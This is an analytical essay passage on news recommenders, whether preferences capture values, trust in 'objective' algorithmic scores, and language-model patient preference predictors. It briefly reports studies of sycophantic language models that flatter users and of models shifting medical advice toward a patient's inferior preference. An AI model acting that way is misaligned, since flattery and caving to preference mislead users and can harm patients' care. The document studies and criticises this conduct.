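Kim and colleagues point out that nobody can rate every post she sees, and that ratings of a few posts don't generalise well. Even a complete set of ratings wouldn't show that the news reader wanted less news altogether, as she concluded after her week of thought, because she can't express that by preferring one post to another. In Kleinberg and colleagues' terms, ratings might help a company estimate *v*, the value of its posts, but not *W*, the value of whatever else she might do with her evening. The company would have to ask whether she was glad of the time she had spent.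 Her answer, like the reflective endorsement in Kanwal and Tran's condition, would come from someone whose preferences the app may have changed.

Controls let people act on their wants instead of reporting them. Researchers have tried sliders for different topics, filters for rude posts and menus of ranking methods. According to Kim and colleagues, people often struggle to use such controls and don't understand how their actions affect the feed. Stray and colleagues also distinguish feeling in control from being in control. Placebo controls, which do nothing, can make people more satisfied, while people may not notice even large effects of controls that work. So people's satisfaction with a company's controls doesn't show that the company gives them what they want.

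The most useful controls may be the ones people set in advance, such as the ten o'clock lock that the reader asked for in the afternoon. In the model of the two selves, these controls let system 2 decide before system 1 can react. Suppose that turning off autoplay reduces *p* from 0.8 to 0.5. With the earlier numbers, her visits would shrink from nine items to six, and her benefit would rise from 1 to 4. A company that judged the change by engagement would see a one-third drop and probably turn autoplay back on.

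Giving people control can also mean helping them to harm themselves. Stray and colleagues ask what a platform should do if a user asks for dieting videos, but it can infer that she has an eating disorder and there is evidence that such videos are bad for people like her. She may have thought carefully about the request, so the platform can't dismiss it as an impulse. The danger to her is a strong reason to refuse. Saying that she doesn't really want the videos would be the kind of claim Berlin objected to, and it might well be false.

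### Replacing preferences with values

Some researchers think preferences are the wrong thing to collect, so collecting better ones won't be enough. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 papers about aligning AI systems, mainly language models, with human values. Of those papers, 79% didn't define values, 91% didn't specify whose values the system should follow, and 82% used preferences as a substitute for values. A typical method is to show someone two answers from a language model and record which one she prefers. Smart and colleagues object that this can reduce complicated ideas, which people learn within a particular culture, to a series of binary choices.

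The review looked for papers that cited four influential ones, most of them about training models on human preferences, so it isn't very surprising that the papers it found also rely on preferences. Some of its classifications were also uncertain. The reviewers agreed 85.5% of the time about whether a paper treated values as preferences or principles, but only 52.8% of the time about whether its account of values was "thin" or "thick" (roughly, one that describes values in their social setting). The 82% figure is therefore more reliable than the finding that two-thirds of the papers had a thin account.

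The criticism is convincing for news feeds even if the percentages are slightly inaccurate. When a reader opens one angry post instead of another, she shows which of the two she prefers. It would be strange to call that preference one of her values, and even stranger to call the sum of ten thousand such choices her values.

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes how information about a person's values is lost when institutions pass them along as numbers. For example, someone joins a social network because she wants meaningful connection. The recommender records this as engagement, the company as daily active users, and the stock market as quarterly revenue, from which nobody could work out what she had wanted.

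Edelman and colleagues argue that preferences are badly suited to this job because a ranking of options doesn't include the reasons for it. If someone puts her career before her relationships, the ranking is the same whether she is ambitious or giving in to pressure from her family. They add that removing preferences caused by addiction or poor information requires an outside standard, as it did when economists tried to purify Joe's choice between cake and fruit.

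Edelman and colleagues think that writing values down in ordinary language isn't enough. People asked about their values often answer with political slogans, and in a long conversation with an AI system they may adopt its suggestions as their own. Edelman and colleagues propose "thick models of value", which would restrict what counts as a value, much as a grammar restricts which strings of words count as sentences without telling anyone what to say. A thick model might require that a value matter to someone as more than a means to something else, that it have some connection with what people do, or that it remain beneficial from many points of view. It could also require anyone who replaces one value with another to explain what the old one had missed.

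One method of this kind uses a language model to interview people. In an example from Edelman and colleagues, people are asked how ChatGPT should help a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. Many would start with "pro-life" or "pro-choice". The interviewer asks instead what they would pay attention to when deciding what to say to her, and they might say they would try to be kind or supportive. People who disagree about abortion may agree on much of this.

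If asked in such an interview what makes an evening's reading worthwhile, the news reader might say that it helps her understand why her neighbours disagree with her. That would explain why she asked for in-depth reporting and why she sometimes opens angry posts, and it would give the app a reason to show her some angry posts and not others. But the interview might also help create the value it records, as Blair and colleagues' dialogues about respect may have done.

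Edelman and colleagues admit that thick models are "still mostly theoretical" and have few working examples. They also claim, less convincingly, that such models wouldn't impose any particular view of a good life. Somebody has to decide that a craving doesn't count as a value while a feeling of responsibility does, or that a woman who has stopped caring about the news has grown wiser and not just tired. Edelman and colleagues want to base these decisions on philosophical theories of how people learn and reason about values, and they mention reflective equilibrium as one way to justify shared principles. Moral epistemology would therefore be needed to justify the rules for what counts as a value in a way that people with different values could accept.

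Even a perfect model of the reader's values would miss some of her wants, such as Watson's silly quiz. The company would still have to decide how much of her Sunday afternoon to give to quizzes, and she may never have formed a view about that.

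## When a recommendation that looks objective deserves trust

Suppose the news app starts to show a figure beside each post, and an angry post about the council carries the label "94% match for you". A formula calculated that figure from thousands of the reader's own choices, without anyone at the company entering it, and the same formula runs for every other user. Her sister's opinion of the posts has none of these advantages, so the figure can seem objective and the sister's opinion merely personal.

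People use "objective" for at least three different things:

- The figure comes from a fixed procedure. The same record of choices always gives the same number, whoever does the calculation.
- The figure is accurate about what it measures. If it stands for the chance that she will open the post, she opens about 94 of every 100 posts with that label.
- The figure is correct about what she values. She would still judge the post worth reading on reflection.

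A recommendation can follow a fixed procedure and correctly predict what a reader will do, yet be wrong about what she values. The app's figure can be wrong in this way. The reader does open 94 of every 100 such posts, as it predicts, but after a week of thought she still wants less news. A horoscope that a computer works out from someone's date of birth also follows a fixed procedure, and it isn't accurate about anything. An old friend may be right about the reader's values without following any procedure or being able to guess which posts she will open tonight.

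The local campaigner also opens 94 of every 100 recommendations, but on reflection she thinks they are worth her evenings. The label is equally accurate about what both women open, but it is right only about what the campaigner values. Better predictions of what they open wouldn't help the company tell them apart, because they open the same things. The word "match" makes this difference easy to miss, whereas "You will probably open this" would be true of both women and neither would mistake it for advice.

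### What a fixed procedure is good for

Following a fixed procedure still has some value. In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), the historian Theodore Porter argued that officials rely on numbers mostly when other people distrust their judgement. One of his main examples is the US Army Corps of Engineers, which builds dams and harbours. When powerful opponents attacked its projects, the Corps adopted stricter and more uniform rules for comparing costs with benefits. Such rules make it harder to approve a dam as a favour, but someone still has to decide what counts as a benefit and how much it is worth.

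A company that runs a news feed is in a similar position. Few readers would trust its employees to decide what they should read, and a formula gives readers some assurance that nobody has singled them out. But employees decided that opening an article would count towards a match and that regretting it wouldn't. Porter thought that numbers let officials make decisions without seeming to make them, and a match score can do the same for a company.

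### When people defer to algorithms

Experiments from the 2010s found that people sometimes trust algorithms too much and sometimes too little. Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore (2019) gave people identical advice and varied only whether they attributed it to an algorithm or to other people. Participants guessed a stranger's weight from a photograph, forecast how songs would do in the charts, or predicted how attractive one person would find another. They moved their answers further towards the advice when they believed it came from an algorithm. Experienced forecasters gave the algorithm less weight than lay people did, which made their forecasts less accurate.

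Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey (2015) found that people who had watched an algorithm make forecasts were less willing to rely on it than people who hadn't, even when they had seen it beat a human forecaster. They lost confidence in it more quickly than in a person who made the same mistake. This is compatible with Logg's apparently opposite result, because Logg's participants mostly hadn't seen the algorithm get anything wrong. A match score may be closer to Logg's experiments, since the reader will rarely see it obviously fail.

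Noah Castelo, Maarten Bos and Donald Lehmann (2019) found that people trust algorithms less with tasks they regard as subjective, such as giving dating advice, than with tasks they regard as objective, such as giving financial advice. Trust rose when the researchers described a task as one that benefits from measurement. Printing "94%" beside a post might therefore make people trust the recommendation partly because it makes the choice of what to read look measurable. The label would then increase trust without giving the reader any more evidence about her values.

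Language models have since made it much easier to get personal and moral advice from a machine. In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (2025), Danica Dillion and colleagues asked Americans to rate advice on ethical dilemmas. Participants rated GPT-4o's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than advice from The Ethicist, a *New York Times* column. These ratings measure how good the advice seemed, and advice can seem good just because it is well written.

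Myra Cheng and colleagues studied a case where answers that seem good may not be. Their 2025 paper reports two experiments on sycophantic AI, which flatters or agrees with its users too readily. The experiments involved 1,604 people, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their own lives. After talking to a sycophantic model, people were more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers more highly and trusted it more. The flattery gave them no evidence that they were in the right, though some of them may have been.

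A model's advice can also drift towards what someone has already told it. *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care* (2026) tested language models on simulated medical conversations. By the fifth turn, the models had switched their advice in 14.5% of conversations where the patient was neutral, and in 45.3% of those where the patient preferred an inferior option. The figures were almost the same when a caregiver spoke instead of the patient. The experiment didn't measure whether anyone trusted the models, but a patient who trusted the final answer would be trusting advice that her own preference had helped to shape.

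### What the app borrows from other people

The "94% match" depends on other people's choices as well as the reader's. King (2019) argues in *Presumptuous aim attribution, conformity, and the ethics of artificial social cognition* that predicting someone's preferences this way can be objectionable even when the prediction is right. He imagines Celina, a student who will get one of three campus jobs: selling university merchandise, monitoring car parks or helping in the philosophy department. In one version, she chooses the sales job herself. In another, she is travelling, and her parents choose it for her because they know she likes new experiences and dislikes being assertive. In the last, an administrator looks at her photograph and decides that a cheerful, attractive young woman would enjoy the attention. The job is the same each time, but only the administrator seems to have done something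 wrong.

King calls attributing a want to someone *presumptuous* if it rests mainly on the evidence that most people who share some characteristic with her have that want. Recommenders do this when they infer a person's wants from those of similar users. King accepts that such reasoning may be more accurate than trying to understand someone as an individual, but he objects that it treats her as an instance of a pattern.

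The alternative is to ask what purpose would make sense of a person's choices. King's example is Sara, who buys a swimsuit, a towel, sunglasses and a shampoo that removes chlorine. A company might find that most people who buy these things soon visit an outdoor pool, and predict that Sara will too. Somebody could reach the same conclusion by reasoning that a swimsuit suggests swimming, sunglasses suggest being outdoors, and the shampoo would be pointless at the beach. Both methods rely on generalisations, but reasoning about Sara's purposes gives her something to correct. She can say that she bought the shampoo because the tap water at home is full of chlorine. She would find it much harder to answer a prediction based only on what similar customers do.

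King's other argument is that attributing too specific a want to someone produces no error signal. Suppose the reader wants something absorbing before bed, and a puzzle or a short story would do as well as an angry post. The app offers the post and she opens it. The app is wrong that she wanted an angry post in particular, but she has no reason to protest, so the company records a success. If the app had offered gardening tips, she would have ignored them and the company would have learned of its mistake.

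Such recommendations can also become true because people follow them. People tend to stick with a specific aim once they have adopted it, so after a few months the reader may really want angry posts at bedtime. And because the app picked them by looking at similar users, she will have become more like those users.

King proposes this as a possible mechanism but doesn't measure how often it happens. He thinks it would be hard to test by experiment, because accepting an offer doesn't show how specific a person's aim was. A company could partly test it by replacing the angry posts with puzzles on randomly chosen nights and asking her the next morning whether anything was missing. If she was just as content with the puzzles, the app had been too specific about what she wanted. King also notes that offering a list of options would reduce the problem.

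### Acting against your own ideals

A recommendation may lead a person to violate a definite ideal she already holds. Karlan calls this inauthenticity in *Authenticity in algorithm-aided decision-making*. He borrows the philosopher David Brink's account, on which an action is authentic if it follows the ideals a person reflectively and sincerely accepts at the time.

One of his examples is Hallie, a hiring manager who wants to treat her more than 250 applicants fairly. Software cuts the list to 15, she interviews six of them, and the person she hires does well. If the software marked people down for features irrelevant to the job, she has acted against her own commitment to fairness, although everything she could see looked fine. In one version, she asks how the software works, and the company says that is a business secret. In another, a human assistant draws up the list instead. He tells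 her he was looking for the "right kind of people", and she throws the list out.

The comparison makes human assistants look a little better than they are, since they may lie about their reasons or, as the choice-blindness experiments suggest, unknowingly make them up. But Hallie can at least question an assistant and compare his answers with the applications he picked.

Karlan thinks the risk is greatest when a decision is complex, an opaque algorithm does a substantial part of the work, and the user knows little about such systems. He recommends using opaque algorithms sparingly, building ones that people can interpret, and teaching people how algorithms tend to go wrong. He doesn't claim that authenticity outweighs everything else. If Hallie didn't care about fairness, she could accept her assistant's prejudices authentically, and there would be nothing good about it.

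A harder case concerns Georgia, a graduate student who is choosing between philosophy and law school and wants to read a representative range of views. In one version, law schools have secretly paid a search engine to promote articles that favour law. In another, the search engine works normally and happens to show her the same articles. Karlan resists treating the two cases alike. But both frustrate her commitment to reading a representative range of views equally, so his definition seems to imply that both decisions are inauthentic. It may be better to accept this and add that, in the first case, the law schools also wronged her by manipulating what she saw.

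On Karlan's account, the news reader has a reasonable complaint against the app if she has already decided to spend less time on news. Her complaint is much weaker if she hasn't yet formed a view, because the app can't lead her to violate an ideal she doesn't have.

### Learning about yourself from a feed

A recommender might help someone form a considered view of what she wants. In *Recommended Selves*, Brown (2025) thinks that being authentic involves understanding yourself as well as acting on desires you endorse, and that other people's recommendations contribute to this understanding. For example, a mother who asks her son how he would feel about breaking bad news to patients may help him see that he doesn't want to be an oncologist.

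Brown's main example is Hao, a bisexual man in his forties who has been with his wife since his twenties. His attraction to men has come to play little part in his life. He notices that his feed has a lot of content aimed at LGBTQ+ people, concludes that he behaves like one of them, and starts to explore this side of himself. The BBC journalist Ellie House reported a similar experience: before she realised she was bisexual, Netflix recommended series with lesbian storylines and Spotify recommended a "sapphic" playlist.

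The philosopher Casey Doyle objects to letting algorithms tell us about our own minds. His example is an Amazon wristband that guessed people's emotions from their tone of voice. He thinks something would be wrong with a man who said he was angry *because* his wristband had told him so. People who defer in this way, Doyle thinks, give up the job of making up their own minds. Brown replies that Hao and House didn't defer, because they treated what they saw in their feeds as a question and answered it for themselves.

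This is a good reply, but the feed may have prompted the question for a misleading reason. Hao may see this content because he lives in the Castro, a San Francisco neighbourhood with many LGBTQ+ residents. Brown also imagines Farah, a progressive Muslim who sees a lot of content for conservative Muslim women. She concludes that she must behave like a conservative, and limits contact with her relatives to change this. If the recommendations were based only on her London address, she has distanced herself from her family to get rid of a trait she may never have had.

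Brown therefore wants recommenders to give users explanations and control. An explanation such as "users like you enjoyed this" wouldn't help Farah, because she couldn't tell from it whether the other users resemble her in what they do or only in where they live. Control can also get in the way of self-discovery, since House would never have asked for a sapphic playlist. Brown suggests telling users which group the system has compared them with, and asking whether they want more of what that group likes.

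An explanation like this could still influence its reader. If the app accurately tells her that she behaves like people who never miss an argument about the council, she may be appalled and stop, or start to think of herself as one of them. Either way, she would be reacting to a fact about her behaviour, which puts her in a better position than Farah.

### The best case for deferring

The strongest argument for trusting a recommender is that people are often bad at predicting their own behavior. Suppose the reader opens the app every night expecting to stay for ten minutes but always stays for an hour. If the app predicts an hour, she should believe it over her own estimate, especially when she has an early train to catch.

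Some evidence suggests that systems can learn a lot about individuals. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) describes a project in which researchers built simulations of 1,052 people from two-hour interviews. The simulations matched people's answers to a general social survey about 85% as well as the people matched their own answers when they retook it two weeks later. For example, if someone repeated 80% of her original answers, a simulation that matched 68% of them would score 85%, because 68 is 85% of 80.

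That is impressive, but the simulations predicted people's answers slightly less well than people's own earlier answers did, and they predicted only stated wants and opinions.

If a system predicts only what the reader will do, its predictions don't reveal her values, even if they are more accurate than her own. Predicting that both of Frankfurt's addicts will take the drug, for example, wouldn't show which of them hates taking it.

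A system would deserve much more trust if it could predict people's considered judgements. To test this, researchers could interview several hundred people about their reading habits, ask them what they expect to conclude after a week of careful thought, and have the system make its own predictions. The system's predictions would stay sealed until the week was over so that people couldn't adopt them. If the system was right 90% of the time and the people only 60%, it would be reasonable to say that it had detected something about what they value before they could put it into words.

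Even then, the reader shouldn't skip the week of thought. The system might have learned that people who spend a week thinking about their phones usually end up feeling guilty, and guilt may be a poor reason to change, so she would still have to consider whether the predicted conclusion was a good one. The prediction might also rest on reasons that no longer apply to her. If she wins a seat on the council, her friends will see at once why she now follows every local argument, but a system that learned from how she spent her evenings last year may take months to adjust.

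So she has good reason to defer to the system when it predicts something she cares about and has a record of predicting it better than she does. Suppose she rates each evening the next morning, and over fifty evenings the app forecasts her ratings better than she can. She should then trust the app about which evenings she will be glad of. But she can't tell from those ratings how much being glad of an evening should count against keeping up with the council.

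### The patient who can't answer

In hospital, someone may have to act on a prediction of what a patient would want when the patient can't confirm it. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) begins with S, a 26-year-old married woman whose heart stopped at home. Six months later she is in a persistent vegetative state and depends on artificial nutrition and hydration. She left no instructions, and her husband and parents disagree strongly about whether she would have wanted this to continue.

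Many legal systems ask families to decide as the patient would have decided. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* separates this standard into a factual question about what she would have chosen and a moral claim that others ought to follow the answer. A predictor can help only with the factual question.

Earp and colleagues say that when it is medically unclear which treatment is best, relatives answer this question only slightly better than chance. Annette Rid and David Wendler therefore proposed a Patient Preference Predictor, which would survey the public about hypothetical treatments and estimate what a patient would want from characteristics such as her age and gender. Critics made the same complaint about presumptuousness as King, though with much more at stake. They objected that S might not be like other women of 26, and that her doctors should act on her own values and reasons.

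Earp and colleagues propose a personalised version to meet the objection. They would further train a language model on material about one patient, such as her emails, medical records, and answers to questions about trade-offs between treatments. The model might then indicate that S would want to continue, even if most women like her would not.

Some critics reply that a machine can't appreciate anyone's reasons, so its predictions don't respect the patient's autonomy. Earp and colleagues think this sets a higher standard for machines than for people. If S had told her husband what she wanted without explaining why, nobody would accuse him of disrespect for passing it on. That seems right, but he would be reporting what S had said about her treatment. A model's inference from her old emails about other things would be much more speculative.

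Georg Starke and Ralf Jox worried that the model might fall back on the views most common in its original training data. Earp and colleagues regard this as a technical problem that further training could solve. The problem deserves a separate test, because average accuracy could hide it. A model that gave everyone the majority's answer would do well on most patients but fail those with unusual values, for whom a personalised predictor matters most.

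Starke, Jox and others have since built their own, simpler predictor, described in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (Starke, Schopp and colleagues, 2025). They used survey data from 1,811 Swiss people to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart stopped. One model used only demographic data, one used information likely to be in medical records, and one used richer information about personal preferences. All three predicted more accurately than the participants' partners, and accuracy reached 70.6%.

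An accuracy of 70.6% may be only a small improvement on relatives and other surrogates, who were right 68% of the time according to a 2006 systematic review. Predicting the same answer for everyone could also score well. If, say, 60% of the participants wanted resuscitation, always predicting "yes" would be right 60% of the time. The participants were answering about an imagined emergency, so the test measured how accurately their stated wants were predicted, but not whether they would stand by those answers. By April 2026 Earp and colleagues hadn't completed a prototype of their own version, which would use a language model.

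A deeper difficulty is deciding what the predictor should predict. Suppose a patient would have refused an injection because she was terrified of needles, although she badly wanted to get well. Earp and colleagues say that the predictor should follow her deeper values and recommend the injection, and most people would agree. But researchers can check predictions of choices by asking competent people to choose, while to check predictions of deeper values, they must first decide which choices to set aside. That is easy with a fear of needles but harder with a fear of depending on other people, which might be an obstacle to what she values or might reflect one of the things she values most. As with Joe and his cake, somebody has to decide, and accuracy figures don't show whether they decided well.

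Doctors and relatives may also give the answer too much weight. Earp and colleagues acknowledge that language models can sound equally confident with or without good evidence, and critics worry that a distressed family will find it hard to resist a number. Earp and colleagues propose to display the model's uncertainty, make its use optional and leave the decision with people. These are sensible precautions, though displaying uncertainty will help only if the model can estimate it well. In one survey, German doctors were generally hesitant about such tools, but some expected greater objectivity and less bias from them. They would be right to expect a consistent procedure, but a consistent procedure can still be wrong about what S wanted.

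Karlan describes how this can go wrong. A doctor called Dahlia, who cares deeply about her patients' wishes, follows a predictor and performs an aggressive treatment. The patient survives but tells Dahlia she would rather not have faced the painful complications. Dahlia had no better source of information, so it would be harsh to blame her, but she still did something the patient didn't want.

Earp and colleagues mention a suggestion that people use a predictor to draft instructions for their future care while they are still well, then correct its mistakes. This seems to avoid much of the trouble, since the document would record what they had actually approved. It wouldn't help S, who can no longer correct a draft, and people who dislike planning for their own death may also dislike checking a draft about it.

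### What a user should be able to find out

Before the reader gives any weight to "94% match", she should be able to find out what the company measured. The figure might be the chance that she opens the post, that she reads to the end, or that she is glad the next day that she read it. It might be based mostly on her own history or on that of people in her postcode. If the company doesn't know, as may happen with a very complex system, it should at least stop calling the figure a match.

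She should also be able to learn whose standard defined success. Two systems can follow fixed procedures and still use different standards for what is best. *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (2026) compared how aggressively language models would treat the same simulated patients. GPT-5.2's recommendations scored 4.0 for aggressiveness in a heart case and 3.0 in a cancer case, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet's scored 2.0 in both. The models also recommended more aggressive treatment when patients put a long life first, and less when they put quality of life first. Two cases are too few to show how these models behave in general. But a patient who consulted one of them would have had no way of knowing that another might lean toward less aggressive treatment.

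Finally, she should be able to contest the result, and her objection should make a difference. People do use controls that bind them. In an experiment that Brown describes, 78% of participants set limits on their phone use that they couldn't easily override, and kept using them to the end. Their screen time fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%. If the news reader sets such a limit, the company could treat it as evidence that its match scores had missed something. Or it could treat the limit as an obstacle and send her more notifications before ten o'clock. She would then have controlled her phone without correcting the company's beliefs about her.
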